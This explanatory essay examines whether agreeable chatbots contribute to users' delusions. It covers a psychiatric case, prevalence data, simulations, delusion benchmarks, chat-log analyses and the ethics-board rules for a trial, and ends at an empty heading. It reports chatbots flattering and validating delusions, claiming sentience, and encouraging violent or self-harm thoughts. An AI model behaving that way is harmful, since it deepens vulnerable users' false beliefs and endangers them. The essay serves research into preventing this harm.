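# How to ethically run experiments that could worsen users' grip on reality

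## Agreeable chatbots, delusions and the missing causal evidence

Psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. In many of these accounts, the chatbot agreed with the person at nearly every step. Researchers do not yet know whether the agreement helped to produce the delusions or only accompanied an illness already under way. They could test this by giving some people a more agreeable chatbot than others and comparing what happens to their beliefs, but the experiment might make some participants ill.

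### A published case

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), published one of the first such cases in the psychiatric literature. Their patient, whom they call Ms. A, was 26 and worked in medicine. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never had a psychotic or manic episode. She understood well how language models work, though she had not used a chatbot before.

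After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available in ChatGPT. She asked about mundane things, but also whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". Some replies warned that the chatbot could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. Others listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" as "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, one reply assured her that she was neither crazy nor stuck, but "at the edge of something".

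Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and disorganized, and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved completely on one of these, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the methylphenidate and the antidepressant. She also went back to using ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. By then it ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping poorly during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

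Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs before the first admission that the chatbot had "a facilitating or mediating role" in the delusions. But they also note that the chatbot's strong encouragement preceded only the first episode. The second arose largely without encouragement, which makes the chatbot's role look more incidental. Methylphenidate and lost sleep preceded both episodes, and the patient described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". An outside expert, the Columbia neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

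### What the terms mean

Sycophancy, or agreeableness, is a model's tendency to affirm what a user says or wants to hear, whether or not it is warranted. Agreeing with a correct statement is not in itself sycophantic. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace the tendency to training. Companies tune chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. People like information that supports what they already believe, so they rate agreeable answers higher, and training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable.

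A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. It is one possible feature of psychosis, a wider detachment from reality. An AI-associated delusion is one that forms or grows during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The press usually calls this "AI psychosis". Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists on Ms. A's case, objects to that name in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* because it implies that AI causes the psychosis directly, "which may not be true". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of language models, notes that the phenomenon is not an established diagnosis.

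*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines the phenomenon more narrowly, reserving the term for persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot "actively co-constructed" over sustained interaction. This definition may fit the real cases well, but it already includes the chatbot's role in forming the belief, and an experiment on causes needs a term that leaves that role open.

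### How common the problem appears

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. It also estimated that about one message in 10,000 contains such signs. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as the ethicist Irina Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

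OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement shift the estimate considerably, and that a detector sensitive enough to find them will also flag people who are well. More importantly for the causal question, the figure includes people who would have shown signs of psychosis or mania even if they had never used a chatbot, and OpenAI gave no comparison rate for similar people who do not use ChatGPT.

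In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read those notes by hand. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes recorded harmless chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. The team judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new ones in three who were previously healthy.

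Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Their figure covers more than three years and is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians happened to record a harmful chatbot interaction in their notes. OpenAI estimated the share of its general user base with symptoms in a single week, whether or not the symptoms were linked to the chatbot.

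Aarhus University's *New research* summarizes a Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. That is about five times the Vanderbilt share, though the Danish team also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and worsened eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". His view is plausible because the search could find only patients who happened to bring up their chatbot use. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, doctors in that hospital system do not routinely ask patients about their technology habits.

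John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, read the news stories about AI psychosis and expected a wave of patients. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he reports that it never came, and that emergency departments and clinics look "very different" from the press coverage. The safest conclusion is that recorded cases are rare among psychiatric patients, that an unknown number go unrecorded, and that nobody has a good count for the far larger population who never see a psychiatrist.

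### Three readings of the association

If delusions and heavy chatbot use occur together more often than chance would predict, the simplest explanation is that chatbots cause delusions by affirming and elaborating on users' half-formed ideas until they become fixed beliefs. Østergaard, who warned of this in 2023, says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his personal opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

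An emerging illness could also drive the chatbot use. In an interview with UCSF (2026), Sarma compares this to a patient of his who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it. Someone who is sleeping little, full of energy and preoccupied with a hidden message may likewise talk to a chatbot all night, because it is available at any hour and will discuss the message.

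Chatbot use and delusions may also reinforce each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose a loop in which a user's suspicion shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply strengthens the suspicion, and the user's next message carries that stronger suspicion back to the chatbot. They produced the loop in simulated conversations between two copies of a language model, but they describe many aspects of their account as speculative for real users. Sarma's middle possibility also fits here, that some people would have fallen ill anyway but the chatbot made them ill sooner or more severely. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability at all, but he isn't certain.

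These explanations call for different remedies. If the chatbot causes the delusions, a less agreeable chatbot should prevent some of them. If the illness leads people to use the chatbot heavily, changing the chatbot would do little, and it would be more useful to treat heavy night-time use as a warning sign. If the illness and the chatbot use worsen each other, a less agreeable chatbot might not prevent the illness but could slow it or make it milder.

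### Why case reports and surveys cannot choose between them

A case report cannot show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot. Ms. A might have ended up in the same hospital if she had spent those two nights awake on methylphenidate reading her brother's old emails instead of talking to a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with an obvious alternative cause, and treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary one. More reports would not solve this problem, because cases reach a journal or a newspaper only when they are severe. As Augustin and colleagues note, nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and stay well, and no reported case has established causation.

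Surveys do include people who stay well, but it is hard to tell from them which way causation runs. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a standard screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. Among those who had used chatbots, 22% of the elevated-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. A quarter of the elevated-risk group agreed that "AI communicates things to me that only I can understand", compared with 8% of the others. All three readings predict this pattern, as does a fourth that Buck and Maheux also raise, in which some other factor increases both chatbot use and symptoms. Possible factors include insomnia, social isolation, unstable mood and stimulant drugs,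 which *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper on how chatbot behavior could alter belief, lists among the recurring features of reported cases.

Following people over time may not show whether heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. Buck and Maheux point out that schizophrenia and related disorders usually follow a period of weaker symptoms. Heavy chatbot use that started months before the diagnosis may therefore have started after the illness did.

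The Vanderbilt finding about first episodes is ambiguous in the same way. Chatbots may be triggering psychosis in vulnerable people. It is just as plausible that people in a first episode turn to a chatbot because they have frightening experiences and no diagnosis to explain them, whereas someone ten years into treatment can call a psychiatrist. The raters also sorted patients by whether they judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, so the counts already include a judgment about cause. Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but chatbot use and press attention were growing over the same period. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation.

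### What random assignment would add

Suppose that in one year 2% of heavy chatbot users and 0.5% of light users develop a delusion. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is the effect of heavy use on the heavy users, plus the gap that would have existed even if both groups had been light users, because the heavy users were already sleeping worse, lonelier or further into an illness. A survey measures only the sum. Statisticians can adjust for sleep or loneliness if someone recorded them, but not for a vulnerability that nobody measured.

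Random assignment removes the second quantity. Researchers would assign participants by lottery to either a more agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one. Stimulant use, family history, sleep habits and unmeasured vulnerabilities would then differ between the two groups only by chance, and these differences would tend to be smaller in a larger trial. An emerging illness could not have led anyone to the more agreeable chatbot, because they were assigned by lottery. If beliefs hardened more in that group than chance would explain, the chatbot must have influenced the participants.

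The same design could detect a feedback loop. Researchers could let participants decide how long to talk, then check whether those in the agreeable arm had longer sessions as their beliefs strengthened. If the two arms had similar outcomes after enough exposure and with enough participants, that would support the idea that illness comes first.

Even a randomized trial gives only an average effect, so it couldn't establish whether Ms. A in particular would have stayed well with a blunter chatbot. Rare outcomes also require very large trials. If 0.07% of people in one arm became ill and the agreeable chatbot doubled that rate in the other, a trial would need roughly 34,000 people per arm for a conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers running a smaller trial would have to recruit people who are more likely to become ill, or settle for milder outcomes such as overconfidence,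 which some randomized trials of chatbots have already measured.

### The dilemma

Østergaard has called for experiments of this general kind, in which researchers would measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to chatbots. To be informative, such a trial needs a chatbot agreeable enough, conversations long enough and participants susceptible enough for beliefs to change, but these features also make it dangerous. The agreeable chatbot is safe if sycophancy has no effect, but if sycophancy causes delusions, some of the people the research is meant to protect will become ill because researchers assigned them to that chatbot.

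Regulators and companies could act without running the trial. Østergaard thinks the evidence already justifies regulation, and companies have not waited for proof. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies falling short of its own standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, but nobody knows whether fewer users became delusional as a result. Caution can also do harm, since some of the patients in the Danish records used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

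Meanwhile, people continue to use agreeable chatbots without being screened, and nobody is assigned to notice when a particular user gets worse. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so an effect on one in 100,000 of them would reach 8,000 people. A trial might expose a few hundred people, but its researchers would be exposing them deliberately.

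## What can be learned without exposing anyone

Researchers should not put people at risk for knowledge they could get another way. So a trial of an agreeable chatbot is defensible only for questions that simulations, existing chat logs and changes companies have already made cannot answer. Some researchers would rule out such a trial altogether. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) call a controlled experiment the gold standard for showing that chatbots influence users' delusions, but also unethical, and they analyzed chat logs instead. Work of this kind has already established a good deal about how chatbots behave but much less about how people respond.

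### Formal models

It isn't obvious that agreement alone could lead a sensible person into a false belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested the idea on an imaginary user who reasons perfectly. She is unsure about a yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. In the model, the true answer is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

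1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she just stated, whether or not the claim is true. A parameter, π, sets the share of replies that are sycophantic.
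4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports against vaccines than for them, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. An impartial chatbot has less than a 1% chance of making her that sure, because 60% of its reports point toward the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives her evidence for whichever view she last voiced. A few unlucky rounds make her more likely to voice the false view. The chatbot then supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

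Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were already more common than with the impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiraled. They also tried a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer at every level, so false information alone does not explain the result.

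Limiting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements makes spirals rarer but does not end them. Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous. A chatbot that can invent evidence can always back her up. A truthful one can do so only if at least one of its two pieces of evidence is misleading, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64%. An impartial chatbot would give her a misleading report only 40% of the time. While she considers both views equally likely, the truthful sycophant does no harm on average, because it also picks out favorable evidence whenever she says vaccines are safe. But if by chance she becomes more than about 71% confident in the false view, more than half of its reports will support that view, and she will tend to drift further toward it.

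Warning the user also helps only partly. When Chandra and colleagues let the simulated user suspect sycophancy and estimate its extent, spirals became much rarer, but they stayed above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates (π) from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher rates, the chatbot agreed so reliably that she recognized the sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot that told only truths misled this wary user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Researchers planning a trial should therefore not assume that telling participants about sycophancy will fully protect them.

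The model shows that a user can spiral into a false belief without being irrational. It cannot show that real users spiral for the same reason, because the modelers chose how the simulated user responds. The simulated user consults only the chatbot and would change her mind if it began reporting evidence impartially, so her belief is closer to a confident mistake than to a delusion.

### Simulated users

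Researchers can test real chatbots by writing the user's side of the conversation themselves. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a test called psychosis-bench. It has 16 scenarios of 12 user messages each, in which a user goes from loneliness or curiosity to an early delusional idea, then a fixed belief, and finally a request for help acting on it. Half of the scenarios state the delusion and the harmful intent openly, and the other half disguise them as ordinary requests.

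The team ran the scenarios on eight models and had another model score the replies. The average score was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (validating or amplifying it), ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models suggested professional or other support in about 37% of the turns where the team looked for it. The models did worse when the scenario disguised the delusion.

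Psychosis-bench follows a fixed script, so the simulated user sends the same next message whether the chatbot has gently asked about his sleep or hailed him as a messiah. The benchmark can rank chatbots by how they respond to delusional statements, but it can't show whether a better response would have changed a user's mind.

Twelve messages are also few compared with the hundreds or thousands in reported cases. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user, in conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The team then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to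 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behavior.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew, for example by challenging the belief more or directing Lee, the fictional user, to outside help. A short test can therefore make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it would be in a long conversation. The findings are based on this one fictional user and, for nearly every message, a single reply from each model. The study was exempt from ethics review because no people took part.

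A second language model can play the user and react to what the chatbot writes. Dohnány and colleagues used this method to study their proposed feedback loop. In 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with varying degrees of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. They acknowledge that using simulated users limits what they can conclude about human thinking.

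*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) has since measured how far simulated users depart from real ones. Huang searched a large collection of ChatGPT conversations for moments when the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a user's stated position. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator continuing the same conversations pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot's position was correct.

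In one of these conversations, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. A simulated user who corrects his own delusion is of little use for studying how delusions grow. Two Claude-based simulators came much closer to matching how differently real users respond to challenge and endorsement, though they pushed back far too often overall, so better simulators may reduce this problem.

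Simulated users also differ from real ones in other ways that could make safety tests misleading. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too alike in style and lacking in realistic frustration. For mental health, *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that it is unclear what a realistic simulated conversation should look like, since therapy transcripts bear little resemblance to conversations with chatbots.

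*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a problem with simulated users that more realistic role-play would not solve. A language model fills in whatever the researcher's prompt leaves open about the user. It might portray a lonelier person when the chatbot is agreeable and a more confident one when the chatbot is blunt. The two groups would then consist of different kinds of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. Specifying the user's relevant attributes in the prompt substantially reduces this difference, but nobody yet knows which attributes are relevant to delusions.

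### Logs from people who became delusional

Chat logs show what real users wrote, including things they might not remember or mention to a doctor. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label 28 behaviors and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

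These numbers have no comparison group. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, journalists referred others, and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This selection makes sense for describing delusional conversations. But if chatbots just as often flatter people who stay well, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 became delusional.

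Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 messages from 19 such users to examine who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion gives later messages a push in the same direction, and the push fades with each turn. There are four kinds of push, because the user and the chatbot can each influence the other and also their own later messages. For a user's message, the equation is

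log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + (β₁ × z₁) + (β₂ × z₂)

where z₁ is the accumulated, fading push from the chatbot's earlier messages, z₂ is the same for the user's own, and each β gives the strength of that kind of push. The team fitted the model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user. Leaving it out made the fit far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988 where about 8 would have been significant.

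Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, with the effect halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but took almost twice as long to fade. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on it on average, roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. This suggests a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies may matter as much as its agreement with the user, so a trial that varied only agreement could miss part of the effect.

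"Influence" here means only that one side's delusional messages help predict the other's. An emerging mania could cause the user's increasingly strange questions, the chatbot's increasingly strange answers, and the user's later delusional statements, even if the answers had no effect. Labeling errors could also exaggerate the chatbot's role. The labeling model missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it misses a user's hint at a delusion and the chatbot then spells the idea out, the chatbot will seem to have introduced it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for labeling errors and that timing alone does not establish a cause.

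### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can also use old logs to test newer chatbots. In Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* (2026), a model receives part of a real conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and writes the next reply. Another model checks the reply for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion or encouraging self-harm. Each test uses the original transcript, without replies generated in earlier tests. *DelusionEval* uses 589 conversation histories from 18 users.

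The original chatbots showed behaviors related to delusions in 86.2% of the replies tested, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Longer conversation histories made some behaviors worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of earlier conversation.

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it scored only 50.3% when the team reran it on the same histories. Part of the gap arises because the team chose these passages for their harmful replies, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. The original chatbots may also have had memories of other conversations, or hidden instructions, that the replay lacks. The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a more informative baseline for newer models than the original transcripts, which exaggerate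 their improvement.

A replay holds the conversation constant and varies only the chatbot, but it measures only the chatbot's next reply. The user's next message in the log responded to a different chatbot, so nobody knows what that user would have written to GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues say they could not run a comparison with live users, human or simulated, because it was too difficult to design.

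### Natural experiments

Companies regularly change or retire chatbots for their own reasons. Researchers can compare users before and after such a change without exposing anyone to anything new, and unlike a simulation, this natural experiment involves real people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 changes to chatbots that people used as companions and analyzed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. For each change, the study estimated the trend over the preceding 90 days and looked for a departure from it over the next two weeks. It used three unrelated forums, including one about movies, to help account for wider shifts in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose as soon as the changes took effect.

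Do and colleagues measured distress about losing or changing a companion, but did not measure delusions. Their method could in principle track delusional statements too, but a change to a chatbot rarely affects only its agreeableness. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts about the removal of GPT-4o and found that some users mourned a companion, while others complained that they had built their work around the model. If users' mental health changed after GPT-4o disappeared, the cause could be grief, a disrupted routine or reduced sycophancy.

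The timing of reported harm is just as hard to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts of harm that a support group had collected, 86 of which gave a month of onset. Most of those onsets fell between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The number of users was growing. The support group began collecting the accounts in August 2025, so recent cases may have been more likely to reach it. Any of these factors could have produced the cluster.

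People also choose which chatbot they use after a change. As *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash. Those who went back to it were probably more attached to it than those who did not, so comparing the two groups would bring back the selection problem. Studies that do not follow individuals have the further weakness that they may compare different people before and after a change. For example, *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of Character AI, a companion app, across versions, and each version may have had different reviewers.

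A better natural experiment would look at a change to a chatbot's agreeableness alone that reached some regions weeks before others, and compare medical records between them. It would need a very large population, because the Vanderbilt search found 28 cases in about 40 months, and at less than one case a month even a doubling would be hard to tell from chance.

### What is left for a human trial

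There is a strong case for acting without a trial when a safer reply takes nothing of value from users, as when a chatbot declines to confirm that someone's reflection is a malevolent entity. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement of delusions is preventable, and that developers should now match the safer models they tested. A regulator could require this without knowing how many people the riskier models harm. The case is weaker for everyday agreeableness, which some people find comforting or useful. To decide how much to reduce it, a company or regulator would need to know how much harm the reduction would prevent.

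None of the work described so far measures the size of that effect in real people. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the share of users who spiral ranges from almost none to half, depending on how sycophantic the chatbot is and what the user assumes about it. The benchmarks score only the chatbots' replies. A trial could compare how much people's confidence in a belief changes when they talk to a more agreeable chatbot and when they talk to a less agreeable one.

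It is also unclear who is susceptible. The logs come from people who were already delusional when researchers first studied them, and include nobody who had similar conversations and stayed well. In a trial, researchers could record participants' sleep, loneliness and unusual beliefs beforehand, then see whose beliefs changed most. That would require participants who differ in these respects, which conflicts with excluding everyone who might be vulnerable.

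Mehta and colleagues object to an experiment because they consider it unethical to deliberately bring on long delusional episodes like those in their logs. A trial could instead look for small, temporary changes in ordinary beliefs. Whether such changes reveal anything about delusions depends partly on how long they last, and the existing evidence is weakest on this point. Mehta and colleagues estimated fading over conversational turns, and a log ends when the person stops typing. To find out whether a belief is still stronger a week later, researchers would have to contact participants again, and they would need a plan for anyone whose belief had not returned to where it started.

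## How ethics boards judge a risky study

Before running such a trial, researchers must get approval from an ethics board, which US universities and hospitals call an institutional review board (IRB). IRBs apply federal regulations called the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so it doesn't cover many of the experiments that companies run on their own users.

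The Common Rule rests on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means keeping harm low and making sure the benefits justify it. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. These principles can conflict in a trial of agreeable chatbots. People prone to delusions have the most to gain from the results, which is a reason of justice to include them, but the chatbot might make them ill, which is a reason of beneficence to leave them out.

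### The order of decisions

A board has at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, one a nonscientist, and one a person with no other tie to the institution. The board can also consult outside experts, such as a psychiatrist, who advise but do not vote. A proposal goes through up to four steps:

1. The board or its staff decide whether the project is research on people. Assigning volunteers to different chatbots to learn how chatbots affect beliefs clearly is.
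2. They check whether it is exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree to take part. These must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. Examples in the rule include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room.
3. If the study is not exempt, they decide whether it poses more than minimal risk. If it does not, and it belongs to a type of study on a published federal list, one experienced member can review it alone. This "expedited" review can end in approval but not in rejection.
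4. Any other study goes to a meeting of the full board, which can approve it, require changes or reject it by majority vote.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same criteria for approval. Researchers must reduce the risks as far as a sound design allows, and the remaining risks must be reasonable. They must choose participants fairly, obtain consent unless the board waives it, and add safeguards for vulnerable people. Where appropriate, they must monitor participants' safety and protect their privacy. The board reviews an approved risky study at least once a year and can suspend it if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

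The Common Rule sets no upper limit on risk for adults who can consent. A board may approve a study above minimal risk, though the study can't use shortcuts such as expedited review. In Britain, National Health Service ethics committees offer a similar fast track, called "proportionate review", to studies that raise no material ethical issues. That judgment covers more than whether the risk is minimal.

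### Minimal risk in three chatbot studies

Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical and psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a policy updated in June 2026, gives the example of drawing a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a checkup. Guidance from the US National Science Foundation treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, which includes how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

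Some boards turn this definition into a more practical test. Under the University of Portland's *Minimal Risk*, participants should experience no more stress than in everyday life, and the study should neither cause nor try to cause "long-term significant negative change" in behavior or attitudes.

Suppose volunteers spend ten minutes telling a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. They may come away surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, but a loyal friend could have the same effect. Discussing a real quarrel is somewhat riskier than discussing an invented one, because a participant could go home and end a relationship. But one short chat is unlikely to cause that, so a board could reasonably call the study minimal risk. It might even be exempt, unless the researchers hide the flattery from participants who haven't agreed beforehand to be misled.

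The judgment is harder if the chats go on for three weeks and cover whatever personal dilemmas participants bring. No single session is worse than before, but someone who hears every day that her boss is persecuting her may eventually quit her job. The study is no longer brief, so it isn't exempt. It may still be minimal risk, depending on how far participants' attitudes shift and how soon they shift back, which the researchers may not know. The Portland test also considers whether a study attempts to cause lasting negative change, and a trial testing whether flattery lastingly worsens people's judgment comes close to that. Two boards could disagree here. The full board should probably review the study, because wrongly calling it safe would deprive participants of protection, and an unnecessary review mainly takes up researchers' time.

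A month of validation poses well above minimal risk to people prone to psychosis. The possible harm is a psychotic episode like the one that put Ms. A in hospital for a week. If the month raised each participant's chance of an episode by one percentage point, researchers who assigned 200 people to the agreeable arm should expect to make about two of them ill. They could hardly call this danger negligible when they are running the trial because they suspect that validation strengthens delusions.

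### Whether sycophancy is part of daily life

Even the longer studies could arguably be classified as minimal risk. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and many people discuss their marriages, jobs and health with chatbots. If those chatbots are sycophantic, then people ordinarily talk to sycophantic chatbots. A researcher who asks a participant to spend the evening discussing her husband with ChatGPT exposes her to nothing new if she would have done so anyway.

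This argument is wrong because the Common Rule compares the probability and magnitude of harm, and a common exposure can still be very harmful. Millions of people smoke every day, but no board should call a study minimal risk if it has nonsmokers smoke a pack a day for three weeks. *Defining Minimal Risk in Clinical Research*, from the commercial study-review company WCG, similarly notes that a medical procedure can be common and rarely cause severe complications without meeting the regulatory definition of minimal risk.

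The argument also assumes that everyday sycophancy does little harm, which is what the trial is meant to test. Nobody knows how much harm it does, so comparing a study with everyday use cannot show that the study's risk is small. If everyday use set the standard, researchers could expose participants to more sycophancy without full review each time a company released a more sycophantic chatbot.

It is also unclear whose daily life counts. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* asks whether the phrase refers to healthy people or to those eligible for the study. Seriously ill patients may undergo invasive procedures as part of their ordinary care. If their lives set the standard, researchers could do things to them as "minimal risk" that they could not do to healthy people. Under that standard, a chatbot trial would give less protection to someone who already sleeps badly, has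 frightening suspicions and talks to a chatbot all night than to someone who is well. The University of Washington's *Minimal Risk* avoids this by using the daily life of the general population for every study. That reading is better for a chatbot trial, though it doesn't settle how risky the general population's chatbot use is.

When an ethics board weighs a study's risks, it counts only those that result from the research, not the risks of therapies that participants would receive anyway. Researchers could recruit people who already use an agreeable chatbot, leave half of them on it and move the other half to a less agreeable one. By the same reasoning, this trial would add little risk, although the researchers would need to decide what to do if they saw someone in either group getting worse. The trial would measure how much reducing sycophancy helps, which is what a regulator most needs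 to know. It could not measure the effect of a chatbot more sycophantic than the ones people already use.

### Weighing the risks against the knowledge

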